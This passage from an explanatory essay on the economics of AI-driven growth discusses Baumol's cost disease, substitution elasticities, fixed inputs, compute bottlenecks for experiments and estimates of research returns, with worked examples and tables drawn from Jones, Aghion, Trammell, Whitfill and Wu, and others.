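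The falling share also weakens the feedback through income, in which extra output pays for more chips. The earlier condition for explosive growth assumed an elasticity of one, so automating a given share of tasks always contributed the same amount. If θ is below one, further progress in the fast sector adds less and less to the income available for chips. The feedback through technology doesn't depend on spending shares, so self-improving software could still improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips.

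### The limit when one sector becomes infinite

How much could an infinitely productive sector add to the economy? Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the answer from the sector's initial share of spending, s. When θ is below one, total output raised to the power −(1−θ)/θ is the sum of one term for each sector, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that sector's share of spending. As the fast sector's output becomes infinite, its term shrinks to zero, leaving 1 − s of the original sum. Reversing the power gives the ratio of new output to old:

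new output ÷ old output = (1−s)^(−θ/(1−θ))

| Initial share of the fast sector | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

The first row is an example from a talk Jones gave in May 2026. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so at θ = 0.5, infinite software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The second row shows the effect of automating all cognitive tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume account for half of the two thirds of GDP that workers earn. At their preferred θ of 0.3, making those tasks infinitely productive would raise output by a little under a fifth.

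These figures assume that nothing else changes. If software became free, the programmers and computers that now produce it could move to other sectors and raise output there by about 2 percent. At θ = 0.5, the total gain would be about 4 percent, or about 6 percent once the capital stock had grown in response. That is still a one-time gain, smaller than four years of ordinary growth.

The definition of the sector matters more. The 2 percent covers today's spending on software, but better software might also do work that accountants, lawyers or engineers do now. In that case the fast sector's share is larger than 2 percent, and the second row is a better approximation than the first. The gain also rises quickly as θ approaches one. At a θ of 0.95, infinite software would raise output by 47 percent, and at a θ of one the gain would be infinite.

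### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with rapid productivity growth often make up a shrinking share of the economy, while slow ones become more expensive and take up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues give the example of agriculture, whose share of GDP has fallen towards zero.

Automation can push the other way. Machines' share of income rises when they take over new tasks, but falls when they become more plentiful in the tasks they already do. At θ = 0.5, Aghion and colleagues' equation for these two forces becomes

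machines' income ÷ workers' income = (f ÷ (1−f))² × (L ÷ K)

where f is the automated share of tasks. If f rises from one half to two thirds, the first factor quadruples. If there are also four times as many machines per worker, the second factor falls to a quarter, and the two groups divide income as before.

In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, yet output grows at a steady rate of about 2 percent and only about a third of income goes to machines. People continue to earn the other two thirds because the few tasks left to them are so scarce relative to everything else. An economy can therefore grow steadily for a long time even while some parts of it progress fast.

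### The evidence from computing

Computing is the best historical test, because few products have improved as much. Aghion and colleagues compare the British codebreaking machine Colossus, which performed 500,000 operations a second in 1943, with a Chinese supercomputer that performed 90 million billion in 2016. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent.

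They think the fall since 2000 is what one would expect if θ is below one. But the fall is surprisingly small. If the quantity of computing had risen a thousandfold relative to everything else over that time, then with θ at 0.3 and a fixed set of uses, spending on computers relative to other inputs should have fallen by a factor of ten million. With the same thousandfold rise, a fall from 4.3 to 3.0 percent would imply a θ of about 0.95.

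Even if each existing use of computers has a low θ, their total share can remain almost constant if people keep finding new uses for them. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support this. In their model, the American private sector would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023 if businesses had used machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950. The exact number is uncertain because the estimate relies on ChatGPT to classify which tasks were automated in each decade. Their θ of 0.3 is also uncertain because it comes mainly from studies of how easily machines replace workers. Those studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7 and do not compare software with, say, housing.

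Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asks the same question about the current AI boom. For a small sector, θ is nearly the same as the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If this elasticity is above one for computing, spending on computing grows as its price falls, and AI could come to dominate the economy. Quiggin notes that for decades the elasticity has been so close to one that information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If that continues, he expects AI to transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unaffected, and investors to lose most of the money they put into giant data centres. In November 2026 he considered this outcome a bit more plausible than AI dominating the economy, but thought nobody could tell for sure.

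### Inventing a way round the slow sectors

One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would speed up the slow sectors. It could design better robots, find cheaper ways to build houses, or replace a slow service with something else.

Quiggin's essay, most of which dates from 2005, illustrates both sides of this argument. He had waited six weeks for a printed copy of Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to arrive by steamship. Anyone with an internet connection could already download many books in minutes. Kurzweil expected that people would eventually avoid slow transport by assembling whatever they wanted on the spot from raw atoms. Electronic books have since let readers avoid the wait for shipping, but cement still has to be physically transported.

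Aghion and colleagues model this reply in the fourth of their examples of a singularity. They divide technology into a cognitive part, C, and a physical part, P. AI improves C by itself, and C also speeds up research on P:

change in C = C^(1+p)

change in P = C^σ × F(K, L)

F(K, L) is the contribution of machines and people to physical research. If p is positive, C becomes infinite at a finite date. Physical tasks are essential to production, so output can become infinite only if P does too. Aghion and colleagues conclude that P becomes infinite for any positive spillover σ.

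That is too generous if K and L stay constant. Suppose p = 1 and C starts at 1 and grows by 5 percent a year at first, so that it becomes infinite in year 20. P also starts at 1 but grows by 1 percent a year at first. With σ at 0.5, P has reached only 1.4 by year 20, because its progress becomes infinitely fast only at the very end and is fast too briefly to add much. With σ at 1, P does become infinite, but so slowly that it is still below 4 when C has risen a millionfold. With σ at 2, P is 4.8 in year 19 and about 41 a tenth of a year before the singularity.

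The condition is that σ, the strength of the spillover into physical research, must be at least as large as p, the strength of the cognitive sector's self-improvement. Diminishing returns in physical research slow its progress but do not change this threshold.

A weaker spillover could still transform the economy. In reality, C would stop rising at some very high but finite level. If it stopped at a million in the example with σ at 0.5, P would rise each year by ten times its original level. After a decade, physical technology would be about 100 times better than at the start, but its growth rate would have dropped to 10 percent a year and would keep falling.

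Even if the fast sector grows only exponentially, its spillover can sustain steady growth in the slow one, as software did for chips in the earlier example. Suppose software improves by 20 percent a year, physical research has a β of 3 and a constant workforce, and σ is 0.5. Physical technology and total output then grow by about 3.3 percent a year in the long run.

Natural laws are a more serious obstacle, because research cannot change them. Aghion and colleagues contrast computing with power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly. By Carnot's theorem, the temperatures between which an engine operates limit the share of heat it can turn into useful work. For steam at 600°C and surroundings at 27°C, the maximum is about 66 percent. A plant that already converts 40 percent could never produce more than about 1.6 times as much electricity from the same heat. If P has a firm ceiling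 like this, even a very large σ cannot raise P above it.

The objection applies to how well each power plant works, but not to how many there are. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that growth could continue, and even accelerate, if machines did all the remaining tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth can also explode once machines have taken over the last human tasks. However, building more of everything requires space, materials and energy.

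### Land, energy and other fixed inputs

The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that slow organisational and political change could also limit growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, predicts that after 2030 the weak links will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour.

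A fixed input sets a maximum for output only if θ, which here measures how easily everything else can replace that input, is below one. Natural resources account for less than 5 percent of output, so the last row of the table above shows roughly what would happen if everything else became unlimited. At θ = 0.5, output could rise 20-fold, which would take about 150 years at 2 percent growth or 15 years at 20 percent. Output could therefore grow very fast for a long period before the limit matters. At θ = 0.25, output could not triple.

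The maximum also rises when people learn to use resources more efficiently. If technology doubled the output from each hectare of land and each tonne of metal, the maximum would double. Only an input that is both fixed in quantity and impossible to use more efficiently creates a permanent limit.

Trammell's list of candidates includes natural resources, aspects of governance, natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, and the human touch. He gives a chance of about one in three that something like these permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. But he points out that most of them are not needed to make anything else. If a government banned renting beaches and selling artefacts and human labour, measured growth could take off again, although people would be worse off. Slow growth caused by such goods would therefore come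 from how people spend their money, not from any limit on what the economy can produce.

### New goods and the measurement of growth

GDP growth consistently measures living standards if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions regardless of wealth. In reality, the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor do. Weighting by spending shares is even more problematic when people keep inventing new goods. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. More of the goods that existed then could not have replaced a medicine that nobody had invented.

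Trammell illustrates the problem with an economy that at first produces only food, whose quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food, so they gradually spend more on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Yet people have exactly as much food as before, plus the music. If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall below what it would have been if nobody had invented them.

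The mechanism resembles Baumol's cost disease, but the slow sector doesn't have to be essential or old. It can produce a new good that people prefer once they have enough of everything else. Output of that good can grow quickly later, as long as newer goods have replaced it in people's budgets by then.

Trammell takes this to its limit in a model where the output of every good becomes infinite at a finite date, while GDP grows exponentially. New goods keep arriving at a constant rate, and each gets cheaper until it is free. Let i be the fraction of a good's time on the market that remains before it becomes free. Its price is proportional to i, and people buy −log(i) units, using the natural logarithm. This gives

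share of spending = 4 × i × (−log(i))

growth rate of quantity = 1 ÷ (i × (−log(i)))

The spending share is a density, so one has to add it up over a range of goods to get an actual share. Multiplying the two expressions gives 4 for every value of i. Output of goods that are about to become free grows extremely fast, but people spend so little on them that they contribute no more to GDP growth than other goods. If each good stays on the market for 200 years, GDP grows at a constant rate of 4 ÷ 200, or 2 percent a year.

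| Years until a good becomes free | Growth in its quantity per year | Share of spending on goods at least this close to being free |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5.3% | 98% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 60% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 132% | 0.0004% |

*Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* describes a related idea from an interview with Trammell, that "mid-life" goods drive measured growth. New goods have too small a share of spending to matter, and the oldest no longer have much of a share. The post treats how much of the past century's growth this explains as an empirical question. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, also derives long-run GDP growth from a constant flow of new goods, to avoid the knife-edge conditions of other growth models, in which the quantity, quality or variety of goods must increase exponentially.

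The argument shows only that GDP growth can stay constant through an explosion. If people wanted more of the same goods in fixed proportions and robots made everything, GDP would grow as fast as the robots multiplied. Trammell notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he expects machines could eventually do better. He considers this a powerful argument for explosive GDP growth, but he doesn't know how people's tastes would change at such levels of wealth. If machines do automate everything, his middle range for the peak growth rate is ten times to a trillion times today's rate. Allowing for the chance that a fixed input holds GDP back first, he thinks growth is about as likely to peak above ten times its current rate as below it.

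Statisticians could avoid the changing weights by valuing all goods at the prices of a fixed year, but Trammell rejects this too. If somebody turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at the old prices would explode, even though the main change for people would be free orange juice at the beach.

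## Inputs that hold back research itself

Inputs such as human judgement and computing time for experiments can hold back research in a field that improves itself, just as slow sectors hold back output.

### Research tasks that only people can do

Aghion and colleagues divide research into tasks, such as finding sources, sequencing genomes and analysing data. Machines do a share f of the tasks and people do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so θ, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, is below one. Let X be the work of machines and L the work of people, measured in the same units. At θ = 0.5, research effort R follows

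1 ÷ R = f² ÷ X + (1−f)² ÷ L

As machines become more plentiful, the first term shrinks towards zero. For any θ below one, research effort then approaches a limit of L ÷ (1−f)^(1/(1−θ)), which is L ÷ (1−f)² when θ is 0.5. If machines do half the tasks in that case, the limit is four times what the same people could achieve without machines. People have twice as much time for each of their remaining tasks, and the total doubles again because the machines' tasks no longer limit research. Once machines do nine times as much work as people, research effort is at 90 percent of this limit. From then on, it rises almost in proportion to the number of human researchers.

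Suppose β is zero, λ is 1, machines are already plentiful and do half the tasks, and technology grows at 2 percent a year. A new generation of AI then raises the automated share to three quarters. Research effort quadruples, which raises growth to 8 percent, where it stays however many machines the economy adds. The field returns to exponential growth, even though it has no diminishing returns and machines do most of its research. If β is 3 instead, the faster growth is temporary, and technology ends up 59 percent more advanced than it would have been without the new AI.

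Aghion and colleagues consider a θ below one the natural case. If θ were above one, research could proceed without people, and the ordinary accumulation of machines would make growth explode even without new automation. That is hard to reconcile with the steady growth of the past.

### A field that feeds directly on itself

Human tasks don't stop an explosion in a field whose β is below zero. Better technology also speeds up people's work on those tasks, so a fixed human team is enough for a singularity, as in the earlier example with β at −0.1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that when θ is below one, the condition for an explosion is a β below zero. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

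Such an explosion would not necessarily spread. Suppose software has a β of −0.1 and becomes infinitely good, making the AI workforce infinite too. Suppose also that people still do a fifth of the tasks in goods production and in every other field of research, and that these fields use software only to run AI workers. At θ = 0.5, an infinite AI workforce makes the people in each field at most 25 times as productive as they would be without machines. The AI workforce therefore cannot make output explode, nor can the other fields explode unless they too have a β below zero.

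The same limit weakens the feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe, because those loops depend on a larger AI workforce adding to research effort. At θ = 1, a 1 percent larger AI workforce always adds f percent to research effort. At θ = 0.5, with half the tasks automated, the same increase adds 0.5 percent when machines and people do equal amounts of work, but only 0.1 percent when machines do nine times as much and 0.01 percent when they do 99 times as much. At θ = 1, automation could push software's effective degree of diminishing returns, β − λ × f, below zero. When θ is below 1, this reduction shrinks as the AI workforce grows, so an effective value below zero no longer guarantees an explosion.

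### How far a fixed research budget can go

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same reasoning to a single laboratory with a fixed budget. He asks how much faster it could make discoveries if AI became infinitely productive. In his main example, θ is 0.5 and a third of the budget goes to machines and other non-labour inputs.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible increase in the speed of discovery |
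|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |
| 99% | 22,500-fold |

In the first row, AI becomes infinitely good at everything machines do now, but takes over no new tasks. Even the 2.25-fold increase is too high for research as a whole. A laboratory that no longer has to pay for machines can hire 50 percent more people, but all laboratories together cannot do this unless more people become researchers. Without the extra people, the increase would be only 1.5-fold. The increase is also smaller if AI cannot replace some non-labour inputs, such as buildings, telescopes and particle accelerators. If AI can replace half of all non-labour inputs, the laboratory speeds up by 44 percent.

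AI makes far more difference by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the same ones. For a tenfold speed-up, it would have to take over at least slightly more than half of the human tasks, however intelligent it was. If it took over 60 percent, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as now. If it took over 80 percent, they would need to be about 10 times as productive.

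These numbers depend heavily on θ. Jones cites a study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below one in every field and about 0.5 in the median field. However, they estimated how well different people's contributions replace one another, and AI may replace people's contributions more or less well than other people do.

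He also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation for a large regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that pace. But if such calculations made up 2 percent of research, a millionfold speed-up would raise research effort by only 32 percent even at θ = 1. The example shows that speeding up one narrow task cannot transform a field, but it is weak evidence of how low θ is.

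### Automation that keeps advancing

The limit on research effort rises whenever AI takes over more tasks. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so a fixed number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At θ = 0.5, if the human share of tasks falls by 1 percent a year, research effort grows by 2 percent a year. With λ at 1 and β at one half, technology then grows by 4 percent a year with no population growth. If β is zero, the growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year, which is accelerating growth (Type I) but not an explosion.

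For growth to explode, automation usually has to speed up as well. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition that is sufficient to keep human tasks from becoming a tighter bottleneck. It comes from comparing the two terms in the equation for research effort. For a general θ, their ratio is

human term ÷ machine term = ((1−f) ÷ f)^(1/θ) × (X ÷ L)^((1−θ)/θ)

The first factor falls as AI takes over tasks, and the second rises as AI labour becomes more plentiful. The human term doesn't gain weight if the first factor falls at least as fast as the second rises. After multiplying both growth rates by θ, the condition is that the ratio of non-automated to automated tasks falls at least (1−θ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour rises. An extra 1 percent of AI labour then always adds at least as much to research effort as it does today. The tests for explosive growth at θ = 1 therefore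 still work, with AI labour's current weight in research replacing f.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and the ratio of AI to human labour grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, which multiplies it by about 2.7 each year. The ratio of non-automated to automated tasks must then fall at a continuous rate of 50 percent a year, halving about every 17 months. If AI does half the tasks today, it must do two thirds of them after 17 months, 80 percent after 33 months and 89 percent after 50 months.

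At θ = 0.5, each hundredfold increase in AI labour per person requires the task ratio to fall to a tenth of its previous value, however long that increase takes. Starting from 50 percent automation, for example, the first such increase requires 91 percent and the second 99 percent. In an explosion, each hundredfold increase takes less time than the last, so AI has to take over the remaining tasks faster and faster. A higher θ makes this much less demanding. At θ = 0.9, the same increase requires the ratio to fall by only 37 percent.

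If AI can never do some of the tasks, the ratio eventually stops falling and the condition fails. If β is zero or more, the need for human researchers then rules out a singularity, but the limit on research effort may be very high. At θ = 0.5, if people must always do 1 percent of the tasks, research effort can still rise to 10,000 times its level without machines. With λ at 1, that would eventually make technology about 22 times as advanced if β is 3, and 100 million times as advanced if β is 0.5.

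Nobody knows whether such tasks exist. Aghion and colleagues note that people disagree widely about whether AI will be able to do every essential cognitive task. New tools may also create new work for people. Jones mentions particle physics, where computers transformed important tasks but people still do a large share of the research.

### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The condition from Davidson and colleagues compares the growth of AI labour with the speed of automation, but the same AI progress can drive both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Karthik Tadepalli in October 2026, models this connection. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI can already do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Most earlier models combine the two in a single measure of research effort. Tadepalli objects that this makes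 quantity a perfect substitute for quality, which would imply that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do as much work as 1,000 more. If AI can do half the tasks and θ is 0.5, total research effort equals that of 2,000 people.

| Change in AI | Research effort, in human researchers |
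|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| Can do 90% of tasks, but is no more efficient | 2,000 |
| 100 times as efficient, but can still do only half the tasks | 3,960 |
| Both | about 55,000 |

More capability alone doesn't help in this case, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. If only efficiency improves, there are plenty of AI researchers, but they soon have to wait for people to do the other half of the tasks.

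An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in AI technology lets each chip do c percent more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by m percent. With a fixed number of people and chips, growth explodes if both of these conditions hold:

λ × c > β

λ × m ÷ (1−θ) > β

Let λ be 1, and let β and θ both be 0.5. If c is 1 and m is 0.5, each doubling of technology eventually raises the growth rate by 41 percent. If c stays at 1 but m is only 0.1, human tasks become the bottleneck and each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19 percent. Each doubling also lowers the growth rate by 19 percent if m stays at 0.5 but c falls to 0.2, because the AI workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research.

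The condition from Davidson and colleagues is stricter than necessary here. With c at 1, it requires m to be at least 0.5, but growth explodes at any m above 0.25. Between these values, human tasks become a tighter bottleneck, which slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

Tadepalli also tries to measure both margins. In his baseline, AI efficiency on a fixed set of tasks rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely more than the one doubling that an explosion requires.

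Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon reported by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing. He also estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. With θ at 0.61, the return on capability is 3.45, and any value above one is enough.

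Both returns exceed one in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the range of inputs to cover conflicting published estimates. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves matters more than all the other inputs combined.

The capability estimate may be too optimistic because it assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. If AI cannot do some short tasks, such as recognising which of ten experiments is worth running, people will still have to do them even when AI can complete month-long projects, and these tasks could become the bottleneck that the estimate rules out.

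AI may also improve some parts of software much faster than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an example where training a model requires two processes, and the total compute needed is the sum of what each uses. If both use the same amount at first and AI improves only one of them, the total can never fall by more than half. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

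### Computing for experiments

AI researchers that could do every task would still need computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Tadepalli's model leaves out this computing, but if θ is below one, a fixed supply of it would limit AI researchers just as human tasks do.

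Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily computing and researchers could substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their measure, θ, is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs would increase computing per employee if computing became 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate of θ is 2.58. At that value, AI researchers could make up for a lack of computing, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully.

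Their second estimate assumes that research progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow. The resulting estimate of θ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

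The same behaviour can support either conclusion. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and a company responds by using 380 times as much per employee. If the input is computing itself, the company has switched heavily towards it, which implies a θ of about 2.6. But suppose the input is full-size experiments, and the company's best models now take 380 times as much computing to train. Each employee can then run as many experiments as before, even though each one costs 38 times as much relative to wages. The company hasn't cut back on experiments despite the higher price, which implies a θ of zero.

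The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate drops to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a θ below one would rule out an explosion unless β was negative. The later paper on recursive self-improvement, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

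A θ just below one would still allow a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at a θ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast with today's computing. At a θ of 0.89, with equal weights on computing and researchers, the limit would be roughly 300 times.

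The paper on recursive self-improvement suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, possibly with AI workers in place of people to make the experiment cheaper. It also suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But small changes in these inputs would reveal little about θ. If the two inputs have equal weight, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 33 percent at θ = 0.5, 41 percent at θ = 1 and 47 percent at θ = 2.58, and managers could hardly guess precisely enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, research effort would be about 2, 10 and 35 times as high, so an experiment that used AI workers to make such a large increase would be much more informative.

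The answer may depend on whether researchers can use small models to find important improvements that also work on large ones, which Josephson calls a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. One study that Tadepalli cites accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale.

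Better algorithms alone wouldn't remove this limit in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion. Better extrapolation from smaller experiments could remove it, since a company that learned as much from experiments a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A one-time improvement would only raise the limit, but if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, the limit would keep rising.

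## Measured returns to research in chips, software and the whole economy

A sector with a β of zero would be easy to recognise if its research workforce had grown, because its progress would have kept speeding up. Computer chips improved very quickly for half a century, but the rate stayed steady while research effort multiplied, which suggests a β slightly above zero.

### Two growth rates and one assumption

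Nobody can observe β directly, so economists infer it from how fast a technology improved and how fast research effort grew. Taking logarithms of the ideas production function and following it through time, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does, gives

yearly % change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

When technology grows at a constant rate, the left-hand side is zero, which gives the earlier rule that technology grows r times as fast as research effort. These two growth rates are therefore enough to calculate r, but calculating β from r requires an assumption about λ.

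*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the usual baseline. It compares research effort with progress in a range of industries, products and firms. For chips, it uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. Dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 5, so if λ is 1, β is about 0.2. If β had been zero, the 18-fold increase in researchers would have made density double every six weeks by the end of the period, instead of every two years.

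The weak point of this calculation is the count of researchers. *Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, cites critics who argue that reasonable changes to the count alter the results, especially for Moore's law. β would be about 0.09 if the relevant effort rose only fourfold, and about 0.31 if it rose a hundredfold, for example because better design software made each engineer more productive. β would be zero only if effort had stayed constant, which is hard to believe of an industry that grew so much.

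### The whole economy

For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of about 3.1 with λ set to 1, which makes r about 0.32. They measure technology by total factor productivity. They measure research effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, slightly below their figure because they calculate it differently.

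Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted the same data with a model that allows for random ups and downs in productivity. Their estimate of r is similar, at about 0.25. But they could not rule out that λ is zero, meaning that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If λ were zero, a result at least as strong as theirs would still turn up about 13 percent of the time. They conclude that anyone who believes a growing research workforce drove American productivity must believe it for other reasons.

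If λ were zero, steady growth would require β to be zero too, but then adding researchers, human or artificial, would not speed up growth.

### Have firms' returns to research fallen?

Bloom and colleagues infer the growth of ideas from the growth of output, so anything else that slows its growth will look like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues measure ideas separately, by counting patents, in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). They linked American patents to census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, then examined how research spending turns into patents and how patents relate to growth.

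Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period. When a firm doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20 percent in the late 1970s and by about 39 percent in the 2010s. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. Only the part of firms' growth that their patents do not explain declined.

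Earlier studies found falling patents per dollar of research spending, and Fort and colleagues find the same among publicly traded firms. But those firms' share of patents fell from 63 to 55 percent. Manufacturers, which many older studies focused on, saw their share of breakthrough patents (the most novel and influential ones) fall from 73 to 12 percent.

Whether rising patents per dollar contradict a positive β depends on what a patent measures. If each patent adds the same absolute amount to technology, patents per researcher should be proportional to A^(1−β) when λ is 1. Rising patents per dollar would then be compatible with any β below one, but not with a β of 3.1, which implies that patents per researcher should have fallen by about 70 percent in 40 years. If each patent instead improves technology by the same percentage, rising patents per dollar count against any positive β.

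Patents are an unreliable unit, though, because changes in the law can alter their number without any change in research, and many inventions are never patented. Fort and colleagues answer that if patents had become less valuable, their link to growth should have weakened. This reply is good but not conclusive, because their estimates are not causal and a firm can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, which does nothing for the economy as a whole.

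*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, suggests other factors that might have slowed growth, including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest, slower growth of the labour force, and large firms using political connections to hold back competitors. If these factors did slow growth, the usual method overstates β. They could also prevent millions of AI researchers from producing a boom.

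Whether other forces could have hidden a β of zero depends on λ. In the census data, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. If β were zero and λ were 1, growth of 2 percent a year should have risen to 6 percent, so other forces would have had to remove 4 percentage points, which seems far too much. If λ were instead 0.48, the latest figure for a single firm, growth should have risen to only 3.4 percent, and a drag of 1.4 points is easier to imagine. But λ for the economy may differ from λ for a firm, because when all firms expand their research at once, they duplicate more of each other's work but also have more discoveries to learn from.

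### Weaker researchers and new products

Ekerdt and Wu, whose work Fort and colleagues summarise, argue that research draws in less suitable people as it expands. The average researcher then achieves less even if ideas are no harder to find, which may explain part of the measured decline in returns. Dividing spending by an average wage doesn't fully correct for the change in who does research, because the last person hired may be less productive than the average.

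For example, if the ability of the average researcher fell by 1 percent a year, effective research effort in the American economy grew by about 4.15 percent a year instead of 5.15 percent. That would raise r from 0.27 to 0.34 and lower β from about 3.7 to 2.9. β would fall to zero only if falling ability canceled all the growth of the research workforce. Ekerdt and Wu also find that such declines are temporary and last only while the share of workers in research keeps rising.

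A different objection is that data on individual products cannot settle the question for the whole economy. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, research gets harder on every product, but new products keep resetting the difficulty. One of their examples is the move from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, so a β of 0.2 could be right for integrated circuits and too high for computing hardware in general.

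A better test would follow one human need through several generations of technology. Bloom and colleagues considered doing this with the price of light, which has a long historical record, but gave up because they could not work out which research to count. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper. Their cases therefore tend to be technologies with a clearly defined research effort, which may also be the ones where a single approach is gradually running out of possible improvements.

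### Chess engines, computer vision and AI training

Software progress feeds back into AI research most directly, but it is harder to measure than progress in chips. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers record almost every improvement. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho measured how much less computation newer versions needed to play as well as older ones, and used the number of tests developers ran each day as a measure of research effort.

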